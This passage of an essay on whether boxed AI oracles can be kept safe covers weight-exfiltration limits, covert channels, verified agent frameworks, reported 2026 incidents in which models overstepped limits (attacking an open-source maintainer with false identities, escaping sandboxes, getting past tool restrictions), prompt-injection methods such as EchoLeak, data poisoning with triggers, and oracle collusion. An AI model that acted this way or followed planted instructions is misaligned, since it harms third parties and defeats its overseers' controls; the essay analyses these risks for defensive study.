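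Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on computers with no outside connection. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still lists the limits among its main controls and says they make copying out "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The security programme is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop the most capable state attackers.

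Limits of this kind are attractive because they do not require outwitting an attacker. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues) traces the idea to a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If the only wire out of a computer can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who fully controls the computer still cannot remove more than that in a day.

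The limit has to be high enough for the company to send its customers their answers. By a rough estimate in the same post, OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A leading model is about the same size, so a limit just high enough for the customers would delay a thief by only about a day. But a thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, and somebody would presumably notice. The company could also set the limit lower if it compressed the customers' text.

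This is probably the closest any company has come to throttling a boxed machine, and it should work against one kind of escape, in which a model tries to copy its own weights to another computer. The model would face the same delay as a human thief. The number of bits is the right measure here because a thief needs most of the weights before the model will run.

A persuasive paragraph requires far less data. A 500-token answer takes up about two kilobytes as plain text, so a terabyte can hold roughly 500 million of them. A volume limit strict enough to stop one harmful answer would stop nearly all the company's answers, leaving it with no service to sell.

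Commercial assistants don't meet the premise of limited output, because they write whole pages to anyone who asks. A limit could easily be added, and some software already accepts only a label from a model, such as "spam" or "not spam". But even a perfectly enforced limit is insufficient, because the label that gets through can be wrong. Cutting the oracle's answer from 5 bits to 1 would not protect the children on the school bus from a wrong "yes". The engineer would be safer if she treated the "yes" as a reason to test the bridge before letting the bus cross.

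## Whether the model affects anything while it computes

Limiting an oracle's answer does not protect against an oracle that can act before it answers. The second premise of the safety argument is therefore that nothing except the answer leaves the box while the system computes. More exactly, if two computations end in the same answer, the world outside the box should be the same after both until someone reads that answer. A computation that sends an email before answering "yes" fails this test even if the "yes" is correct.

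No real machine passes the test perfectly. A computer draws electricity, gives off heat and takes time, in amounts that vary with what it is computing. The practical question is how much the system can do or signal through effects like these and through any connections its owners have left open.

### Leaks that nobody designed

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone tried to box an AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) defined the *confinement problem* as the task of preventing a program from leaking a customer's private data to the program's owner. For example, a firm might run its payroll through a rented tax program and need to keep the payroll data from the program's owner.

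Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might use *storage*, such as a file that its owner can read later. It might use a *legitimate channel*, meaning an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill, which the owner has to see and whose amount can carry a few bits or a few tens of bits. Finally, it might use a *covert channel*, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can make a shared computer busier or less busy, and another program on the same computer can detect the change. Lampson pointed out that a message can get through even if this effect is tiny, as long as it is not zero, because the sender can encode the message to survive the noise.

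The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since even a routine request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed *masking* instead. The customer decides in advance what will go into every legitimate and covert channel, for instance by fixing the price and the running time, and the operating system enforces the decision. Where that is too burdensome, the customer can accept a limit on how many bits leak. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

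Lampson's program can leak data to its owner, who is outside and knows how to decode its signals. A sealed oracle may have nobody to signal to, so covert channels are probably less useful to it. But Lampson was concerned only with leaked data, and an oracle could do damage without outside help, such as by interfering with the software that monitors it.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, applied computer security to AI containment and divided the problem into seven parts. Designers need a model of the threat, specific barriers, and a way to keep sensitive information from the AI, such as manuals for the hardware it runs on. They have to allow for human error and install tripwires that shut the system down when something looks wrong. If one barrier fails, the others must still work. The containment also has to be convenient enough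 that researchers don't disable part of it to get their work done.

They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product for isolating software had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They therefore recommend combining different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one is not enough for the AI to escape. Disconnecting the machine from all networks is one such barrier, but it does not stop an AI from tampering with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware inside the room.

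They also expected people to choose containment by its cost. "Light" containment, such as firewalls and ordinary sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted software), is cheap but would probably not hold a superintelligence. "Heavy" containment includes Christiano's encrypted box and a data center in a very inaccessible place. They thought developers racing against competitors would probably not use heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

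### No general test for harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the *halting problem* to argue that containment is impossible in principle. The halting problem is the task of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

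Suppose there were a procedure Harm(R, D) that always decided correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It then does something harmful.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T finishes, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I. For example, if T searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops when it finds one, deciding whether HaltHarm is dangerous means settling the conjecture. Using the procedure Harm on HaltHarm would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

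The proof is correct, but it sets a demanding standard for containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A cautious container that also stops many harmless programs fails this definition, though it might prevent harm well. A container also doesn't have to know whether a program would ever finish, because it can stop every program after an hour.

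More importantly, a container can restrict what any program is able to do, so it does not have to judge which programs are dangerous. The proof itself relies on such a restriction. Alfonseca and colleagues need the first step of HaltHarm to be harmless whatever T is, and they say it is harmless on the grounds that a Turing machine (the idealised computer of the theory) "is isolated from the external world". All the harm comes from the second step, a harmful operation that they assume the program can carry out. If the container makes that operation unavailable, every program is harmless while it runs.

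Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers can already prove that programs in safety-critical uses such as train scheduling behave properly, but only when the programs and their inputs are highly restricted. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such methods would not apply to a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change, because it would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world. This is a good objection to restricting the program, but a much weaker one to restricting the program's effects, which doesn't limit how complicated the computation can be.

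The undecidability argument does apply to the oracle's answer. The answer has to leave the box, and whether people will be harmed by acting on it depends on the whole world, so no restriction on the machine can settle the question. The argument therefore gives little reason to give up the premise of no side effects, but more reason to doubt that a checker could ever certify all kinds of advice as harmless.

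### Proving what the surrounding software allows

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a mathematical proof about restricting a model's effects in working software. The proof is about the agent framework, the program that receives a language model's requests and carries them out. A framework is ordinary code, which programmers have been proving things about for decades, whereas nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network.

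Suppose the county engineer's assistant can make only three kinds of request: read a file, run an approved tool such as the load calculator, or finish. The method then goes as follows:

1. The developer fixes the list of actions. Anything the model writes has to become one of these before it can have an effect.
2. The developer writes a policy for the effects, for instance that the software may read files only in the Mill Street folder.
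3. The proof treats the model as a procedure with unknown contents that may return any action on the list at any moment. It assumes nothing about the model's training, intelligence or intentions.
4. A proof-checking program confirms that a simplified description of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
5. It then confirms that every step of a detailed description of the framework matches a permitted step of the simplified one. The two start in matching states, and each step keeps them matched, so by induction the detailed version obeys the policy too.

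In symbols, the result is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and at every step i,

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true.

Here Π is the policy, sᵢ is the state of the software before the step, aᵢ is the action the model requests, eᵢ is the effect the software produces and sᵢ₊₁ is the state afterwards. If the model outputs a request for the county's payroll file, the software denies it, and eᵢ is "no effect". The formula holds for any number of requests in any order.

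Moon and Varshney carried this out for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework with four kinds of action. They proved that it reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. Checking each path through the program took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them.

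The guarantee depends on *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified list of actions. This is nearly the same as the premise of no side effects. The proof assumes it rather than proves it, and shows that if it holds, the agent can have only the effects the policy allows. If the agent can reach the network in some other way, the proof doesn't cover what it does there.

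Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover the operating system, the hardware, or leaks through timing, and they recommend running the verified framework on top of a sandbox to limit the damage from flaws at those levels. One example they give is Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a program more privileges than it was supposed to have. It existed for nearly a decade before researchers disclosed it.

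Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the verified framework, where the only possible mistakes are in the policy itself, but not of the operating system beneath it, where a more capable model is more likely to find another flaw like Copy Fail.

The policy can also be wrong or empty. In one of the trials, the standard policy template had no place for the sensitive action that the agent performed, and a language model that could see the agent's code left the corresponding entry blank. The rule then applied to an empty list, which made it trivially true. The proof passed every check but gave no protection. A proof also puts almost no limit on what the agent can do if one of the permitted actions is "run any command".

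The proof is not meant to cover whether the assistant's statements are true. A verified framework could stop the assistant from emailing a contractor, but it would still let through a false claim that the Mill Street bridge can carry a loaded school bus.

### What models did outside the box in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what happens when models can act while they work. They provide different kinds of evidence about the premise, because in some nobody had tried to keep the model off the internet, and in others somebody had tried and failed.

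The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one of its cybersecurity exercises 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

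AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox. The testers had switched on internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the models needed to download tools. They had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but some of the misconduct occurred in runs without that mistake. The misconduct began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28.

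In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case with simulated internet responses to find out why Mythos 5 had gone ahead with the attack. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code, then edited the model's summary of its work so far to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when they asked it separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay.

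An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still too many failures for an instruction to replace a barrier. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected that it was being tested, which makes its record harder to interpret. Results from any replay that a model can recognise as a simulation are hard to interpret for the same reason.

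*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic reports that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

In another group of cases, the operators believed the model was isolated when it was not. Anthropic described four incidents in September 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. One model mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

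One of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. Staff came across the relevant records only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. An owner who assumes that a model has no side effects therefore needs a way to detect when that assumption has failed, and the absence of complaints is not enough.

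On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Babcock and colleagues had warned of this failure nine years earlier, and it is the strongest evidence here against relying on a single sandbox.

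Models also got around lesser restrictions during work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached data that a website restricted to people with a token or a paid account, got past limits on its web-fetching tool, ran commands on someone else's server, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House on those cases and notified each agency.

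Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. In most of them, the model could not finish its task as instructed, and it worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. The company has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Most systems in use therefore do not meet this premise. Companies give their assistants web search, code and access to files, more to serve customers than for safety reasons, and the AISI test was an extreme case of the same choice. The escape at OpenAI and the workarounds at Anthropic are evidence that restrictions break, at least when a capable model has a task it cannot complete within them. But we cannot infer from such incidents whether a sealed box would hold, because these systems had tools and worked for hours on problems that rewarded persistence, and an oracle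 would not need the tools or that much time.

### A model with no tools and no network

A bare language model on a disconnected computer comes far closer to satisfying the premise than any of the systems in the 2026 incidents. The computer performs much the same arithmetic to produce each token, whatever the text is about. If the model writes "delete the inspection records", the surrounding software only prints the sentence. Most sandbox flaws matter only when the system inside can run code of its own choosing, which this model can't do.

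Lampson identified the remaining leak, which is through the computer's load and the bill. A reasoning model writes a variable amount of hidden text before it answers, so it has some control over how long the answer takes and how much it costs. If the hidden text can be 1 to 10,000 tokens long, its length can carry up to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits to anyone who sees the exact count on the bill. An oracle limited to "yes" or "no" could send over 13 times as much information through the bill as through its answer, which carries at most one bit. Timing would carry less because it is noisier.

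The operators can mask this leak by charging the same for every question and releasing every answer after the same interval, as Christiano proposed for his proof checker, but then the easiest question takes as long as the hardest. If the oracle has no accomplice, the leak may not be worth masking, though it would matter if the operators were relying on limiting the oracle to a few bits of information.

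The software that receives the text must also only display it. A program that automatically opens links or runs code in an answer gives the model a tool, even if no one thinks of it as one. The box also has to be closed during training and testing, because the incidents above happened in tests or in a developer's own work rather than in ordinary use by customers. The argument applies only to systems that work like today's language models. A superintelligence that thought by writing and running its own programs would need a sandbox, with the flaws that sandboxes have.

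Even with a present-day model, users feel pressure to add tools. The engineer's load calculation is more reliable if the assistant can run it as a program, but she then relies on the sandbox and the operating system to contain the assistant. A small verified calculator with no other functions would be a reasonable compromise. Web access is harder to replace. Without it, the model has no information about the bridge beyond its training, so the engineer would have to load the inspection records and the manufacturer's brochure herself and vouch for them, though other people wrote them.

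## Instructions hidden in documents and search results

People who argue for boxed oracles rarely discuss who wrote the documents inside the box, because they assume the operators choose what goes in. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the oracle a read-only store of background information. Whoever wrote that information can still influence the oracle, even though the oracle cannot alter it.

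A document can break the third premise of the safety argument, trusted inputs, by being false, as when an inspection report gives the wrong thickness for a steel beam. It can also break the premise through *prompt injection*, which is text placed in material a model reads that the model then treats as instructions. False documents are an old problem for anyone who takes advice, but prompt injection is newer and comes from the way language models work.

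### An oracle with no aims of its own

Prompt injection works even on an oracle that has no goals, though most worries about oracles concern their goals. An oracle's answer depends on the question and on everything else the oracle reads. The operators choose the question, but an outsider may be able to write some of the other text. An outsider who also knows roughly how the oracle behaves can search for text that produces the answer they want. If they find it, the operators receive the outsider's message from a machine they believe to be impartial.

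Strictly limiting the oracle's output gives little protection against hidden instructions. If the engineer asks whether to accept a contractor's bid, and the oracle can reply only "yes" or "no", the contractor only has to make it reply "yes".

Rewarding the oracle for accuracy should help more. If the oracle loses reward whenever a planted sentence makes its answer wrong, it has a reason to treat such sentences as evidence about whoever wrote them. But this works only for questions where the scorer eventually learns the truth, and it doesn't protect against a false inspection report that the oracle can't check.

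### One stream of tokens

Suppose the engineer asks her assistant to compare three sealants for the bridge deck. The software finds a web page for each and joins everything into one context: the company's standing instructions c, her question q, and the pages d₁, d₂ and d₃. The model then computes

p(next token | c, q, d₁, d₂, d₃).

The model receives its instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one long sequence of tokens, and it applies the same arithmetic to all of them. The software puts markers between the parts, and training teaches the model to treat the parts differently. However, the markers are tokens too, and nothing enforces the distinction the model has learned to make.

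Suppose the maker of the second sealant has hidden an instruction on its page, in white text on a white background that visitors won't notice, for AI systems to describe the product as most engineers' usual choice. A well-trained model will usually ignore the instruction. If it doesn't, the engineer gets a summary with correct prices and drying times that also calls the second sealant the usual choice. The summary doesn't show where that claim came from, and she would have to inspect the page's hidden text to find out. The harm here is small, since she pays a little more for a good sealant.

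In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the user's input, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that a stranger can trick into using its special access on the stranger's behalf.

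### From demonstration to real mailboxes

Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text planted in retrieved material could compromise commercial applications built on language models. A later case shows how such an attack works against a widely used assistant. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's own emails and files. The security researchers at Aim Labs who discovered it found that an outsider could extract private data by sending one email, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. The attack had four steps:

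1. The outsider sent an email with planted instructions, worded so that Microsoft's filter for such text did not recognise them.
2. Copilot read the email as background material while helping the user with something else.
3. Its answer included the address of an image, with private data built into the address. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it missed this one because of its format.
4. The software displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, by way of a Microsoft service that the security settings allowed, and the data left with the request.

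The case shows that several layers of defence can fail together. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it, and nobody found evidence that criminals had used it.

In this attack, the model only wrote an answer. The data leaked because a display program acted on the text. A carefully built box would have prevented that, but the outsider would still have influenced what the user read.

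Criminals are now trying the same idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The finding is stronger evidence that criminals intend to manipulate AI assistants than that they succeed.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

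Designers of defences often test them on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that this is far too easy a test, and tried 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Some were meant for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, measured how close it came to working and used the result to propose a better one. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

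In the original evaluations of the 12 defences, attacks on most of them had success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. One simple defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. As few as 1% of known attacks succeeded against defences of this kind, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Of four separate filters that look for planted instructions, three let through over 90% of adaptive attacks and the other let through 71%. The researchers also compared the automated search with human participants on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

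These attackers had large computing budgets and many attempts, and the automated ones usually got a score after each try. A stranger who plants a sentence on a web page gets no such feedback from the engineer's assistant, although he can practise by opening an account with the same company. Outsiders cannot practise on a sealed oracle, which is a real advantage. They could still practise on a similar model, and attacks often carry over between models. Anthropic built one of its browser tests from attacks developed against an older Claude model, and some of those attacks still worked on newer Claude models.

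### Success rates in 2026

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from the user and on 3.77% of those hidden in other content, a rate about 75 times as high. For OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate on hidden attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

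A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0021, this comes to 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, however, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance of success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 99% by the 24th. Repeated attempts do raise the risk, but the formula probably overstates by how much.

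The rates also depend heavily on the attacker. In July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny described the new Claude Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. There was good evidence for this at the time, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, then trained a stronger automated attacker for programming tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the results for both attackers. Each made 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks, with and without "probes" that inspect incoming text for planted instructions.

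| Model | Attacker | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Tasks broken at least once, no probes | Tasks broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Earlier | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Earlier | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

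Anthropic regards this as a very permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 tasks it then attacked. Fable 5.1 did much better on a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the most resistant model from any other developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Opus 4.8. A separate filter, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, had sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, which weakened the system's protection against these attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter had not flagged those requests, so they may have been the weaker attacks.

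Gray Swan's fixed collection tests for harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending money. The slanted sealant summary would not count as a successful attack. Low success rates on such tests are good news for people who use agents, but they are much weaker evidence that an oracle's answer is free of outside influence.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

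One defence is to train the model to rank its instructions. The company's rules come above the user's requests, and text in a retrieved page has no authority. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while trying to preserve their ability to finish legitimate tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on tests of whether it keeps to the ranking when a user tries to override the rules. This training has clearly reduced the problem by giving models a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will.

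Another approach is to assume the model may be fooled and limit the consequences. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose the engineer wants the sealant comparison emailed to a contractor. A model that sees only her request writes a short program that looks up the pages, extracts the prices, and sends the result to the contractor's address. A second model reads the pages and extracts the prices, but it cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source, and checks a policy before every action. A web page cannot add a recipient, because the first model finished the program before the software fetched the page.

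This resembles Moon and Varshney's verified framework, but the policy can also depend on where the data came from. The protection somewhat reduces usefulness. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the programs are written in restricted Python, which makes it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

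CaMeL protects actions much better than it protects answers. The sealant maker's hidden sentence cannot redirect the email, but it can still slant the comparison in the email. An oracle produces only answers, and supplying documents is pointless unless the answers depend on them, so no design can completely separate the answers from the documents.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For an oracle, this would mean trusting an answer no more than the least trustworthy document behind it. The engineer would then read the sealant comparison as she reads a manufacturer's brochure. This is safe but makes the oracle less useful, since an answer based on 40 web pages would deserve no more trust than the worst of them.

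David C thinks that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He advises developers to limit the damage it can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The "next token" argument shows why there is no guarantee, but it doesn't show that the failure rate must stay high. People also receive orders and information in the same stream of words, and they usually know whose orders to follow. A more capable oracle might be much better at this than present models. But a low average failure rate would not be enough for operators who could not survive one badly wrong answer.

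### Text planted before training

Even if the operators give up web search and check every document by hand, the oracle was still trained on an enormous body of text that they did not choose. *Data poisoning* means planting text in that training data to change how the finished model behaves.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model at every size tested. The researchers trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many planted documents as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

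In the main experiment, the planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The result undermines the hope that larger training sets make poisoning harder. But gibberish is a nuisance, and anyone who saw it would know something was wrong. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to favour one company in advice that otherwise looks sound, which might take many more. The largest model was also small by present standards, and an attacker would still have to get pages past the developer's filters.

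A box offers no protection here, because the operators close it after training. They control the questions, so an attacker needs his trigger to appear in one. But the trigger could be something they would type in good faith, such as the name of a bridge manufacturer. Testing the oracle beforehand may not reveal the problem unless a test question happens to include the trigger. The operators could insist on training data that people had read and approved, but a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 1,650 years to read 260 billion tokens.

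## Memory, persistence and parallel copies

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that each question is a closed episode, so the oracle cannot pursue a plan across several answers. An oracle limited to one answer has to do all its damage there, where a checker or an alert reader might catch it. If it can spread a plan over a hundred answers, each can look innocent. The county engineer would notice an assistant asking for control of the county's files, but she might not notice it seeking the same control gradually, by giving her a year of good advice about the Mill Street bridge and occasionally mentioning how much time one more permission would save.

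A closed episode requires that the oracle remember nothing from earlier questions and gain nothing from later ones. An oracle can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. It may have no memory but still care how its successors do, or it may care only about its present answer but could still use a note from an earlier session about which operator is easiest to flatter.

### Resetting the oracle

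In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of returning the oracle to the same starting state after each task. A reset oracle cannot build a relationship with its operators or gather knowledge about them over months. It also has no time to carry out a plan that takes longer than one answer.

However, a reset does not undo the oracle's effects on people. The paper suggests that one incarnation could shift the operators' opinions in a way that the next would recognize, so that information erased by the reset would survive in people's minds. In one example, an oracle makes such valuable predictions that it gains a secret following. Its successor infers from people's behavior that the followers probably exist, and gives them orders. This is speculative, and it requires the successor to guess what its predecessor did, but an exact copy is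 well placed to do that.

### Reward for one answer only

Resetting the oracle erases its memory but doesn't change its goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the reward be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle pursues only the reward for its next output.

Suppose the operators will ask ten questions, and an honest answer receives an average reward of 0.8. A plan to escape would make the first answer slightly worse, reducing its reward to 0.7, but would raise the reward for each of the other nine to the maximum of 1. The total over ten questions is 10 × 0.8 = 8 for honest answers and 0.7 + 9 × 1 = 9.7 for the plan. An oracle that maximizes its total reward therefore follows the plan, while one with episodic reward, which considers only the current question, rejects it because 0.7 is less than 0.8.

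This protection depends on the plan's first step lowering the oracle's reward. If two answers would earn the same reward, an episodic oracle's objective does not favor the harmless one.

### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Asking several oracles one question each raises the same problem as asking one oracle several questions. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits, so two oracles each supply half of a 10-bit answer.

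Each oracle picks from a list L of 32 messages, and the operators have reason to trust all 32. But they read a pair of messages from L × L, which has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members, and nobody has vetted the pairs. The engineer could make the same mistake with a list of cleaning products that are each safe on the bridge deck. If one oracle recommends bleach and another recommends an ammonia cleaner for the same spot, the mixture gives off a poisonous gas.

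The oracles have a motive to collude if both are still waiting for their rewards when the operators read the combined message. A dangerous message frees both, and each collects more reward than it could have earned honestly. The operators therefore have to check the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before they ask the second.

That is possible only when half an answer is useful on its own. If the engineer is looking for a cracked beam among 1,024, the first oracle can name one of 32 sections. An inspector can then confirm that the section has a crack before the second oracle names one of its 32 beams. But if the answer is a code number, she can't use the first 5 bits until she has the rest.

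Counterfactual oracles, which earn a reward only when nobody reads their answer, have a similar problem. When the system erases an answer, the operators will be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle may anticipate this, and would then predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. The operators wanted to know what would happen if they read neither.

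### An operator locked in with the machine

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed closing the episode with a locked door. They call their design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, and it works like this:

1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave while it is shut.
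2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
3. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first. Any remaining steps earn 0.
4. The operator leaves. The next episode begins only when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

BoMAI picks its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside would not increase its reward. Because safety comes from this timing, the design can allow long and persuasive answers.

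BoMAI still has to learn how the world works, and it might learn the wrong thing. Its experience fits equally well with the theory that its reward is whatever the operator types and the theory that its reward is the number finally stored in the computer's memory. Under the second theory, BoMAI would gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI cannot tell from past experience which theory is right.

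Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.1, a theory that needs 20 extra cells starts with 10²⁰ times less weight. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to simulate the outside world during the episode. A harmless theory can treat that world as frozen until the door opens, so it should need less memory. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

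The proof assumes that the theories BoMAI considers include the true description of the world, that harmful theories which predict accurately need more memory, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the room is as sealed as its designers believe. Cohen and colleagues offer only a proof of concept for the memory assumption: among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents, memory use grew with the size of the environment. The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

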